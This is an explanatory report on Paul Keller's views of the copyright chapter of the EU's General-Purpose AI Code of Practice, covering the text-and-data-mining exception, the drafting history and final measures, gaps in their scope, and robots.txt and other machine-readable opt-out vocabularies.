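# Paul Keller on the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

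## The law, the Code and Keller's part in the debate

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The firm that places such a model on the EU market is its provider. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The EU's AI Act of 2024 left open what a provider has to do in practice to respect copyright when it trains a model on other people's books, articles, images and music. The copyright chapter deals with that question. Rightsholders, technology companies and public-interest groups argued over the chapter through three drafts and are still arguing over how to apply it.

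Paul Keller, who commented on the drafts of the Code and still writes about the final version, is co-founder and director of policy at Open Future, a European think tank that works on copyright, data and AI policy. According to Open Future's biography, *Paul Keller*, he trained as a political scientist, founded the Dutch branch of Creative Commons in 2005, and in 2009 helped found COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain. He is still its president, and from 2015 to 2019 he directed its advocacy on the copyright directive that now governs AI training in the EU. The biography credits him with improving the directive's provisions on the public domain, out-of-commerce works and online platforms, but does not list the rule on data mining, which matters most here.

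Keller writes in several capacities, so this report attributes to him alone only what he signs alone. It attributes a paper he wrote with a colleague to both of them, and COMMUNIA's statements to COMMUNIA, although he presides over the association and Open Future is a member of it. His writing and COMMUNIA's can be hard to separate. In March 2025 he signed Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025), a post on the third draft of the Code. Three days earlier, COMMUNIA had published almost the same text on its own site as *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025), with "our member Open Future" where Keller's version has "we".

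### From the copyright exception to the Code

In EU law, copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's consent, and training a model involves a great deal of copying: developers compile works into datasets and load them into memory. Where they may do this without a licence, it is because of an exception in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. The exception allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining (TDM), which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Two conditions apply. The miner must have lawful access to the work, and the rightsholder must not have reserved the right to mine it. Article 4(3) requires such a reservation, usually called an opt-out, to be express and "appropriate", for instance machine-readable if the work is publicly available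 online. (A separate exception, in Article 3, lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of that one.)

If a newspaper keeps a free archive on the web, a developer may copy it for training under the exception in Article 4. If the newspaper then adds a valid opt-out, the exception no longer covers new copies, and the developer needs a licence to make them.

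All this assumes that training a generative model counts as TDM. *Defining best practices for opting out of ML training* (Keller and Warso, 2023), a policy brief by Keller and Open Future's research director Zuzanna Warso, says that it clearly does and notes that the European Commission had told the European Parliament the same. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has yet to decide. Its first case on generative AI, brought by the Hungarian web publisher Like Company against Google, raised the question, and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinion does not bind the judges, addressed it on 3 November 2026. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports his advice that the Court should declare the training questions inadmissible, partly because nobody has shown that Google trained on the company's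 articles. Szpunar discusses them anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but warns that some of his views on them are provisional. He finds that training involves acts of reproduction, and that the "three-step test", the general limit on copyright exceptions, gives no reason to read the TDM exception differently. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026), a Creative Commons presentation, summarises this as training being allowed under the TDM exception, which fairly reflects where Szpunar leans but is not a ruling.

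The directive leaves enforcement largely to rightsholders, who must discover that someone used their work and then go to court. The AI Act added duties that a provider owes to a regulator. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider to have a copyright policy, meaning a policy for complying with EU copyright law and in particular for identifying and obeying opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, supplies the template for this summary.

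The Code's copyright chapter covers only the first of these duties. When COMMUNIA (2024) commented on the first draft, the official survey form stated that it did not cover Article 53(1)(d). A provider can therefore comply fully with the copyright chapter and still have to publish a summary.

Two independent experts wrote the chapter: Alexander Peukert, as co-chair of the responsible working group, and Céline Castets-Renard, as its vice-chair. The final text, by Peukert and Castets-Renard, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has one commitment, to a copyright policy, and five measures for carrying it out:

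- **Measure 1.1:** write a copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and implement it.
- **Measure 1.2:** when crawling the web, do not get round paywalls or other technical barriers, and leave out sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial-scale infringers.
- **Measure 1.3:** when crawling the web, obey opt-outs in robots.txt, the file in which a site instructs automated crawlers, and in other agreed machine-readable forms.
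- **Measure 1.4:** build in safeguards against infringing outputs, and prohibit infringing uses in the terms of use or, for open-source models, warn users about them.
- **Measure 1.5:** name a contact point for rightsholders and handle their complaints.

### What a provider gets by signing

On its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission offers providers that sign the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under Article 53 but has to find its own way to show that it meets them.

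Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance even with the AI Act. Nor does it amount to compliance with copyright law, which only the national courts and ultimately the Court of Justice can interpret. Peukert and Castets-Renard also make signatories responsible for checking, before they copy anything in a member state, that their policy fits that state's version of the rules, and warn that not doing so may lead to liability. A photographer whose opt-out a crawler missed can therefore sue a signatory that followed all five measures, and a court in Hamburg or Budapest might find that the company infringed copyright even if the AI Office is satisfied with its policy.

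The Code's wording could settle which practices a regulator would accept as a good enough copyright policy, but it could not enlarge or shrink anybody's copyright. For rightsholders who will never bring a lawsuit, what the regulator accepts may well matter more than the extent of their rights.

### Drafts, deadlines and signatures

The experts published their first draft on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that they received 354 written submissions between the two drafts and that around 1,000 stakeholders were involved. The Commission expected the third draft in the week of 17 February 2025, but it came on 11 March. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) gave stakeholders until 30 March to respond and promised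 a final Code in May. The official deadline was 2 May. Jackson's *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (2025) reports that the Code appeared on 10 July. That was ten weeks late and only 23 days before the duties in Article 53 began to apply, on 2 August.

For the first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Its enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) confirms. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed other parts of the Act, did not change that date. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for high-risk AI systems were postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, while copyright policies and training-content summaries stayed on the list for immediate enforcement. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models,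 block market access* (2026), fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

Most of the large Western providers signed. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Anthropic is also a signatory. Meta refused the whole Code, saying that it restricts innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, and according to TechInformed it described the rest as "overreach". Meta and xAI therefore both have to satisfy the copyright obligation in Article 53(1)(c) by some other route. TechInformed also noted that no Chinese company was on the initial list. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has joined since.

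The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 by September. Eight names no longer appeared, none of them a big provider, and one was new.

### The camps, and where Keller stands

Four groups took part in the debate over the copyright chapter. The drafters could not change copyright law, and had to write commitments concrete enough for a regulator to check but mild enough for companies to sign. Providers wanted rules that crawlers can follow automatically across the whole web, and *Copyright & AI*, an industry-side commentary from the Disruptive Competition Project, treats robots.txt as the only opt-out method that qualifies. For rightsholders, control over their works and the income from them were at stake. CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, complained in *From Bad to Worse* (2025) that the third draft "overwhelmingly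 favours AI developers". User-rights groups such as COMMUNIA wanted publicly available material to remain open to reuse, but they did not side with the providers. COMMUNIA (2025) objected that the third draft failed rightsholders on opt-outs and had gone backwards on transparency.

Keller belongs to the last camp, and to understand his position one has to know that he likes the underlying law. Keller and Warso describe the 2019 framework as balanced because researchers can use works freely for science, creators and publishers who actively manage their works can keep them out of commercial training, and the much larger body of material that nobody manages stays available to everyone. Keller gave the same reasons in a podcast interview, AI lab TL;DR's *A Vocabulary for Opting Out of AI Training and TDM*, saying that rightsholders keep "some level of control" and that most publicly available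 works can still be built on.

Keller's complaint is that the opt-out half of this bargain barely works. In 2023 he and Warso judged the framework "largely ineffective" because creators had no recognised way to express an opt-out and most developers had not promised to respect one. They feared that continued failure would push the EU into reopening its copyright legislation, with years of uncertainty for everybody, and urged Europe not to "squander the opportunity to put [the framework] into practice." Keller therefore treats a voluntary code as important, and in a March 2025 post he calls it a "key element" of the EU's approach to AI training. He says there that the third draft had lowered the chapter's ambitions, but he welcomes some of the changes, especially those that helped open-source developers.

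More recently, he has worried about the opposite failure, too much control over web content. In his contribution to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, a blog post of December 2025, Keller warns that without open standards, machine-readable opt-outs could become the basis for a new layer of intermediaries that charge for each visit by a crawler. His remedy is an opt-out vocabulary, an agreed set of terms for the uses a rightsholder wants to exclude. In *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, Keller (2026) argues that the lack of one is becoming a structural risk, but concedes that shared terms would not settle the underlying legal and economic conflicts. He has a stake in this remedy, because he is an editor of the draft vocabulary at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, and the draft grew out of Open Future's own proposal.

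Some rightsholders reject the premise that the TDM exceptions are the relevant law for AI training, and Keller and Warso cite the European Writers Council as one example. Szpunar's provisional view gives Keller some support on that point. Keller and Warso also assumed in 2023 that trained models contain no copies of the works they were trained on, and treated memorisation as an edge case. However, Hollich lists a German decision, GEMA v. OpenAI, which found that ChatGPT infringed copyright both by storing song lyrics in the model and by reproducing them in its answers. If other courts follow it, a provider could obey every opt-out during training and still have an infringing model, and the bargain that Keller defends would cover less of the dispute than he and Warso supposed. Keller does not rely only on opt-outs. His profile on the website Bot Populi, *Paul Keller*, says that his piece there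 develops arguments from *Beyond AI and Copyright*, an Open Future white paper on how to fund a sustainable information ecosystem.

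## Which training data and uses the commitments should cover

Keller's main objection to the third draft concerned the phrase "crawling the World Wide Web". Peukert and Castets-Renard had included it in measures I.2.2, on lawful access and piracy sites, and I.2.3, on opt-outs, which govern most of what goes into a model. Both measures therefore applied only to signatories that ran a web crawler (a program that moves from page to page and copies what it finds) or had someone run one for them. Keller called this a "rather curious limitation". He argued that Article 53(1)(c) does not create special rules for crawling. It requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which protects works no matter how a provider acquires them. Developers have many other ways of getting data, and Keller believed the real concerns arise when they train on it.

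His example was Meta, which had downloaded large collections of books, many of them pirated, over BitTorrent. BitTorrent users fetch pieces of a file from one another's computers without a crawler, so a promise to keep crawlers off piracy sites would not cover these downloads. Keller granted that the example might be extreme.

### A provider that downloads pirated books

The table shows which measures would apply if a signatory did the same and trained a model on pirated novels it had downloaded over BitTorrent. It covers Peukert and Castets-Renard's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and their final text, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*.

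| Measure | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Have a copyright policy (I.2.1, later 1.1) | Applies, but prescribes nothing about torrents | Same |
| Do not circumvent technical protection (I.2.2, later 1.2) | Does not apply: crawling only | Same |
| Exclude piracy sites (I.2.2, later 1.2) | Does not apply: crawling only | Same, though the commitment is firmer |
| Obey opt-outs (I.2.3, later 1.3) | Does not apply: crawling only | Same |
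| Ask about content the signatory did not crawl (I.2.4) | Applies, but only to ask whether scraped works came from crawlers that obey robots.txt | Deleted |
| Limit infringing outputs (I.2.5, later 1.4) | Applies | Applies |
| Accept complaints (I.2.6, later 1.5) | Only about breaches of the Code | Same |

Keller slightly overstated the case when he wrote that the Code does not cover data acquired in any other way. Measure I.2.4 did cover such data, and the measure on outputs applies whatever data the model was trained on. This makes little difference for the pirated novels, because if somebody scanned them or extracted them from e-books, there was no crawler to ask about. The complaints procedure also does little for the novelists. Under the European AI Office's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they could have complained about the unauthorised use of their books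 for training. From the third draft on, they could complain only that the provider had broken its commitments under the Code, and the commitments on access and opt-outs do not mention torrents.

Copyright law is much stricter. Börsenverein (2025), the German publishers' and booksellers' association, reads the TDM exception's condition of lawful access as excluding anything put online illegally. It points out that publishers cannot attach an opt-out to a pirate site, so a developer allowed to mine pirated copies could avoid opt-outs altogether. The Court of Justice would have to confirm that reading, but it is hard to think of one under which torrenting pirated novels counts as lawful access. Rightsholders can therefore sue in a member state if the provider copies the books there, but EU copyright law may not apply to copying done in California.

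The AI Act tries to close that last gap. Under its Recital 106, a provider must have a copyright policy wherever it does the training. The Code's second draft repeated this, but the final chapter does not. The torrenting signatory therefore still has a duty under Article 53(1)(c), and the AI Office could find its policy inadequate despite the signature. But the AI Office may not check, since it will primarily examine whether signatories keep to the Code, according to Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, an article about Peukert's work on the Code. Meta has not signed, so it does not benefit from this focus, and Article 53(1)(c) is not limited to crawling.

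### Lawful access and piracy sites

Keller called the third draft's new wording on access a significant improvement on one of the most problematic points. Under the second draft, signatories that mined works were to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure that their access was lawful. Under the third, they were only to refrain from circumventing technical protection, such as a paywall. His comment comes from a list of other changes in the third draft, which is missing from Open Future's copy of his post but appears in COMMUNIA's.

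COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* sets out the user-rights case against the older wording. The directive allows mining of "lawfully accessible" works, and a miner can arguably meet that condition by not using illegal means to access them. A duty to *ensure* lawful access would require the miner to investigate in advance, which narrows the exception for everyone who relies on it. COMMUNIA also thought that only the Court of Justice could define "lawfully accessible" and that the AI Office had no mandate to do so through a code. Many rightsholders also opposed the measure, but because they feared that "reasonable efforts" would weaken a condition that the law states without qualification.

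This poses a problem for Keller, because the measure he welcomed losing was the only one on training data that plainly covered his BitTorrent example. It applied whenever a signatory mined works, however it obtained them. His two positions are compatible, since the drafters could have barred signatories from taking works from known piracy sources by any technical means without making them verify their access to every page on the web. But he did not propose such a rule in the post, and the third draft narrowed the duty in a way that left the gap.

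The rule on piracy sites changed in every version. In the first draft, the drafters encouraged signatories not to crawl sites on the European Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* objected that the list collects stakeholders' allegations and contains no findings of illegality. The second draft referred instead to "widely known" piracy sites with no substantial legitimate uses, and the third to sites that European courts or public authorities had recognised as such. The Swedish rightsholders' response, Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, complained that this left crawlers free to scrape any pirate site that no court had yet ruled on. The final text kept the official-recognition test but replaced "reasonable efforts" with a firm commitment to exclude the sites. That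 answers Börsenverein's complaint about "reasonable efforts" but not the Swedish one, because a new pirate site stays outside Measure 1.2 until a court or authority acts, although mining it may well infringe copyright from the first day.

### Infringing outputs and open-source models

Keller also welcomed a narrower measure on what models produce. In the first draft, the drafters had encouraged signatories to supply a model only to companies that promised to prevent it from repeatedly producing output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. COMMUNIA argued that this promise would in effect require output filters. Filters can detect similarity, but similarity alone doesn't make an output infringing. A user might want a close copy for private study, quotation or parody.

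The second draft replaced the promise with a commitment by signatories to make best efforts to prevent overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it can reproduce them. The aim was still to avoid infringing output that was identical or recognisably similar to training works. COMMUNIA could not tell whether the drafters meant only similar outputs that infringe or assumed that all similar outputs infringe. Similar outputs do not always infringe, because copyright does not protect artistic style and two people can independently create similar things. Some participants in the working group added that a model may need a degree of overfitting to function.

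Under the third draft, signatories only had to make reasonable efforts to keep a model from memorising protected content "to the extent that it repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs". Keller praised this wording. COMMUNIA also praised it, in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), because it no longer targeted similarity.

The final Code dropped the earlier focus on memorisation. In *GPAI-Start 2. August 2025*, a lawyer's notes on the process, Frank (2025) records that the drafters were reassessing this focus at the closing plenary on 3 July. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chair's reason was that memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. Measure 1.4 now commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training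 content "in an infringing manner".

The drafters' later changes partly reverse what Keller had welcomed. Infringement is still the test, so parody and imitation of someone's style remain safe on paper. But the drafters removed the word "repeatedly", so a single infringing output now matters, and they replaced "reasonable efforts to mitigate" with a commitment to put safeguards in place. They also stopped specifying that the remedy must be in the model. The cheapest safeguard may well be an output filter, which COMMUNIA had opposed since the first draft. A filter also would not cure the kind of infringement by storage that the court found in GEMA v. OpenAI, because the blocked lyrics would stay in the model.

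Open-source developers kept most of the relief they had gained during drafting. The second draft would have required every signatory to prohibit infringing uses in its terms. COMMUNIA explained that a licence with such a restriction no longer counts as open source, and the third draft exempted these developers. The final text requires them to alert users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* describes this as an extension of the commitment, while COMMUNIA says that the earlier improvements survived. Both are right, but Keller was concerned about the licence, which a warning in the documentation does not alter. The relief never exempted open-source developers from the copyright rules as a whole. Peukert (2026), in *The relationship between the AI Act and EU copyright law*, notes that providers of open-source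 models need a copyright policy too.

### Datasets that somebody else collected

Developers often train on datasets compiled by others, and the gap Keller described in March for such datasets had grown by July. Under the first draft, signatories were to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting for a dataset, and the drafters encouraged them to ask how the supplier had dealt with opt-outs. COMMUNIA wanted an exception for openly licensed datasets, because these usually involve no negotiated contract and there is nobody to ask.

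The second draft went much further. For a private dataset, a signatory would seek assurances about the copyright status of the contents, lawful access and the limits of the exceptions, and then check whether those assurances were plausible. If it could not get enough assurances, as with many public datasets, it would read the dataset's description and analyse random samples, but would not have to check every work. The third draft reduced all of this to checking whether the crawlers that collected any scraped material had obeyed robots.txt.

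The final text drops the checks entirely. COMMUNIA reports that the chair told the last plenary that the drafters were considering this because every category of stakeholder had criticised the checks. The critics wanted different things, and rightsholders had asked for a stricter measure. Their joint statement, published by the scientific publishers' association STM, attacked the third draft for watering down due diligence and said that having no Code would be better. Two weeks after the final text was published, Börsenverein's *Stellungnahme zum Kapitel Copyright der endgültigen Fassung des Praxisleitfadens für KI* (2025) called for the deletion to be reversed, saying that numerous pending lawsuits showed such datasets to be the main source of illegal copies in AI training.

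Measures 1.2 and 1.3 apply when a provider commissions a crawl but, oddly, not when it downloads a finished dataset from someone who ignored every opt-out. Peukert and Castets-Renard added a paragraph to Measure 1.3 to make clear that copyright law, including opt-outs, still applies to such material.

### The case for narrower commitments

Keller wrote that he could not see why the drafters had limited the measures to crawling. The drafters' introductory note to the third draft shows that they deliberately applied I.2.2 and I.2.3 to crawled content and I.2.4 to the rest, but it does not defend the division. There is a decent case for it. Crawlers encounter opt-outs in a form that software can read, and a regulator can check whether they complied, while files obtained in other ways may carry no such signal. The narrow scope may also have made firmer commitments possible. Slaughter and May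 note that the commitments on piracy sites and on opt-outs other than robots.txt became absolute in the final text, where earlier versions had asked for reasonable or best efforts.

This explains the opt-out measure better than the one on piracy, because a provider does not need a machine-readable signal to know that a torrent of bestsellers is pirated. According to Goethe University's article, the rules "certainly preclude a Wild West approach" in which developers deliberately train on content from well-known piracy sites. The Code's specific measures do rule this out when developers crawl sites that courts and authorities have recognised as piracy sites, but not when they download through BitTorrent.

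According to the same article, the Commission's influence on the Code "can hardly be overstated" and no draft appeared without its prior coordination. The drafters also heard from Keller's side. Goethe University's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* shows an online meeting with Open Future on 26 February 2025, thirteen days before the third draft came out, and one with Meta a month earlier.

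Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, thinks the duties themselves are a mistake, whereas Keller wanted the drafters to close the gaps in them. Bruegel's *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU’s artificial intelligence copyright* (2025), published the day after Keller's post, identifies the same gaps as Keller and some others. The third draft applied only to data from the web and was more lenient about data collected by third parties. These include research bodies, and rightsholders cannot opt out of mining by such bodies. A developer could also perhaps avoid the copyright measures by training a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model.

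Its argument is about transaction costs. By its figures, opt-outs covered 25 to 30% of online content and were spreading. A developer can negotiate with a few large publishers but not with millions of small rightsholders, so most opted-out material is left out of training. Models get worse and more biased, and start-ups that cannot afford licences fall behind. Most rightsholders earn nothing because they never get to sell the licences they hoped to sell. If that is right, extending the opt-out measures to every source of data would make these problems worse.

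Bruegel returned to the subject after the Code was finalised. Its paper *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) argues that a "subtle weakening" of copyright enforcement won over most major developers. Deleting the dataset checks did weaken enforcement, but the commitments on piracy sites and opt-outs became firmer. Bruegel would prefer the law to regulate outputs, much as patent law lets anyone learn from an invention but reserves its commercial use for the patent holder. It also notes that the copyright rules in the AI Act and the Code cover only training, although models increasingly fetch material from the web while answering questions.

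Bruegel's case is strongest on licensing costs and weakest where Bruegel asserts that training alone does not harm rightsholders' economic interests, which is much of what the two sides dispute. Bruegel counts the rule against pirated content among the measures that "make sense", so it agrees with Keller on his own example, Meta's use of torrents.

### Whether Keller's reading holds

Keller is right about the AI Act. Article 53(1)(c) requires "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights", and the words "in particular" before the duty to obey opt-outs show that this duty is only one part of a wider obligation. The article does not mention crawling. The drafters seem to have read it the same way at first, since their second draft extended the copyright policy to every phase of development, including data collection. Article 56, which Keller did not cite, also supports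 his reading. As Frank summarises it, the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states sit, are to aim for codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

The Code did not necessarily have to contain a specific measure for every source of data. Article 56 sets an aim, and the Commission and the member states judged the Code adequate in time for the August 2025 deadline. The general commitment to a copyright policy is also as broad as Article 53(1)(c), so the AI Office could invoke it against a signatory that trained on torrents. But that signatory has no concrete rules for what its policy must contain, and providing such rules was the reason for having a Code.

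Keller's broad reading is hard to reconcile, however, with COMMUNIA's argument that the output measures should go because Article 53(1)(c) concerns infringement only at the input stage. The article mentions neither inputs nor crawlers. If "Union law on copyright" means all of that law when a provider acquires books, it is difficult to see why it should mean less when the provider's model reproduces them. COMMUNIA's stronger argument, which others in the working group also made, is that the article binds model providers and not the companies that build systems on top of their models.

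## Which opt-outs developers should have to obey

Several opt-outs can apply to a single web page. The site may have a robots.txt file, its photographs may carry rights information inside the image files, and its terms of use may include a paragraph forbidding data mining. Measure 1.3 of the Code commits signatories to obey robots.txt and, under certain conditions, some of the others. More than a year before the Code appeared, Keller set out what he thought a workable opt-out needs, and robots.txt provides only part of that.

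### Four parts of an opt-out

Keller (2024), in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, reduced a provider's opt-out policy to one sentence with four blanks: if you tell us through these channels which works you want to keep out of which uses, we will do this. He called the blanks identifier, vocabulary, infrastructure and effect.

The identifier specifies which work an opt-out covers. A location-based identifier, of which robots.txt is the most widely used, covers whatever is at a web address. A unit-based identifier is tied to an individual work. It may be metadata embedded in a file, as in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), or a fingerprint that software computes from the content, such as the International Standard Content Code (ISCC). Keller wanted providers to support both kinds. A news site that changes every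 hour is easier to cover by its address, while a picture or an e-book that circulates as a file needs an opt-out that travels with it.

The vocabulary defines which uses the rightsholder is refusing. Because TDM covers much more than AI training, a blanket opt-out can also affect search engines and systems that detect pirated copies, both of which many rightsholders want. Keller therefore proposed a narrower opt-out for generative AI alongside the full one. In Open Future's *A vocabulary for opting out of AI training* (2025), he developed this into three nested categories: TDM, AI training within it, and generative AI training within that. A newspaper that opted out of only the innermost category would still let a developer train a spam filter on its articles.

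Infrastructure is the means of recording and finding opt-outs. Robots.txt needs no new infrastructure, but fingerprints need a registry where developers can look them up. Keller left open whether the Commission, a non-profit or a federation of private operators should run it, and warned that checking who owns a work would be difficult.

After an opt-out, the provider excludes the work from the training data for new generative models, unless another copyright exception applies. Keller assumed that nobody can remove a work from a model already trained, so every model needs a cut-off date after which new opt-outs come too late. He wanted that date as close as possible to the start of training, and he wanted providers to publish it. Suppose a crawler copies an online novel in January, the author opts out in March and training starts in June. With a cut-off date in late May, the provider would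 have to drop the novel and should also look for other copies in its data. Keller conceded that such a search is hard for text, which often turns up in fragments, and that it could favour the richest companies.

Measure 1.3 sets neither a vocabulary nor a cut-off date for opt-outs. It concerns what crawlers do when they visit a site, so a signatory whose crawler checked robots.txt in January has kept that commitment even if the author opted out in March.

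### Why robots.txt is not enough

Site owners can use robots.txt to tell crawlers, by name, to stay out, but not to rule out a particular use of their content. An owner who wants to keep a site out of AI training therefore has to list every training crawler and keep watching for new ones. In 2024, Keller proposed a set of generic names, such as `*-genai`, that all developers would promise to treat as applying to their own crawlers.

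Generic names would not resolve his other two objections. Only the person who controls a website can edit its robots.txt, and that person is often not the rightsholder. The file also covers only its own site, so crawlers can collect a work that someone reposts elsewhere.

Suppose a photographer uploads a picture to a portfolio platform. The file's metadata opts out of generative AI training, but the platform's robots.txt allows every crawler. A signatory's crawler can copy the picture for training and still obey robots.txt, as the Code requires. Whether it must also obey the metadata depends on whether the metadata format meets the conditions in the second half of Measure 1.3, which is still in dispute. If the platform strips metadata on upload, as many systems do, the crawler won't find the opt-out in the file.

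The photographer may still have a case in court, because Measure 1.3 leaves intact the right to opt out "in any appropriate manner", and there is a good argument that machine-readable metadata is appropriate. For files whose metadata has been stripped, Keller would rely on the fingerprint registry, where the developer could find the opt-out by computing the picture's fingerprint and looking it up.

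### From "best efforts" to a conditional commitment

In the third draft, Peukert and Castets-Renard asked signatories to obey robots.txt and to make "best efforts" to identify and comply with other appropriate machine-readable protocols. In the final text, signatories commit to identify and comply with those other protocols, without the "best efforts" qualifier. The Commission reprinted the final text in the questionnaire for Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026).

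The commitment covers only protocols that an international or European standardisation organisation has adopted, and protocols that are state-of-the-art, technically implementable, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in a process that the EU facilitates. On the first group, the third draft was looser and accepted the result of any cross-industry standard-setting process. The final text also binds signatories only to later versions of robots.txt that the IETF shows to be feasible for both AI providers and content providers, whereas the third draft bound them to any later version.

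In their note to the third draft, the drafters do not explain why they singled out robots.txt. They probably did so because it already had an IETF specification, RFC 9309, and crawlers already read it. A company can program its crawler to follow that specification, and a regulator can test whether it does. For the metadata in the photographer's file, the drafters would have had to choose a format themselves, and they left that choice to others.

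### Opt-outs in ordinary language

Keller's 2024 brief dealt only with machine-readable opt-outs, so it excluded those in press releases and terms of use. In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg ruled on a terms-of-use clause in *Kneschke v. LAION*. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, had sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI training, for copying one of his pictures from a picture agency's website, which prohibited automated access in its terms. The court found for LAION. It required an opt-out that software can act on, and it judged the clause by the technology of 2021, when LAION made the copy.

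In his post for Wolters Kluwer, Keller approves of the line the court drew but thinks courts can do little more, because they judge one set of facts against past technology and cannot supply the shared vocabulary that automated compliance needs. He argues that the need for this vocabulary follows directly from the court's test. LAION had argued much the same on appeal, saying that software must be able to find a restriction, understand it and classify it without risk of error.

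That goes a little too far. A crawler can obey a blanket refusal in robots.txt without a shared vocabulary. Shared terms become necessary when rightsholders refuse some uses and allow others, or when a developer has to reconcile signals from different systems. Many rightsholders want to choose between uses, so Keller's conclusion may well be right in practice, but the ruling does not establish it.

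Because the ruling focused on 2021, rightsholders can also still argue that terms of use count as a machine-readable opt-out today. Language models can now read the terms and report whether they forbid data mining, and companies that sell such models will find it awkward to deny this. A reader commenting on Keller's post argued that terms and conditions are the only reasonable tool, because most of the web went online before machine-readable opt-outs existed. This is less of a problem for publishers who still control their sites, since they can edit robots.txt today. Authors whose work is on other people's sites can't do that, and they usually don't write those sites' terms of use either.

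### The stalled vocabulary

In 2024 Keller expected that defining a common vocabulary would be "relatively straightforward". The IETF set up its AI Preferences Working Group in January 2025 and aimed to finish by August, when the AI Act's duties would start to apply. In May the group adopted Open Future's proposal as its starting draft. By June, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) had added categories for search and AI inference, which means using a work as input to a model that is already trained. Under its rules, a preference about a narrow category overrides one about a broader category, and if two sources conflict, the refusal normally prevails. The refusal in the photographer's metadata would therefore have overridden a platform setting that allowed AI training.

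Work stalled after a July meeting in London. In his January 2026 brief, Keller describes what divided the group. Publishers wanted to opt out of AI summaries that replace a visit to their site. AI developers resisted, and public-interest participants feared that publishers would gain more control than copyright gives them. Publishers also wanted to stay in search results while refusing AI uses, but companies that run search engines replied that search now depends on AI. (In the third draft, Peukert and Castets-Renard had encouraged signatories with search engines to ensure that opting out did not make content harder to find.) The group also split over whether to keep TDM as a catch-all category. Those in favor of keeping it pointed out that generative AI had arrived before anyone could opt out of it by name.

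The Code made agreement at the IETF even harder, because some participants took its reference to later versions of robots.txt as an attempt to turn IETF standards into EU law for the whole world. Keller rejects this reading, and the Code's wording supports him, because the vocabulary is a separate document, not a new version of robots.txt. After two more meetings failed to produce agreement, the chairs cut the draft to two categories, neither of which had consensus.

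Others moved faster. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, launched Content Signals in September 2025 as an extension of robots.txt. The Really Simple Licensing (RSL) Collective, backed by US online publishers and Cloudflare, developed a protocol that can also specify licence terms and prices. The table lists the uses that each vocabulary distinguishes, according to Keller and the two drafts.

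| Vocabulary | Uses it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Open Future, March 2025 | TDM; AI training; generative AI training |
| IETF draft, June 2025 | The same three, plus search and AI inference |
| Cloudflare Content Signals, September 2025 | Search; AI input; AI training |
| RSL 1.0, late 2025 | All automated processing; all AI uses; AI training; AI input; AI index; search |
| IETF draft, end of 2025 | Foundation model production; search |

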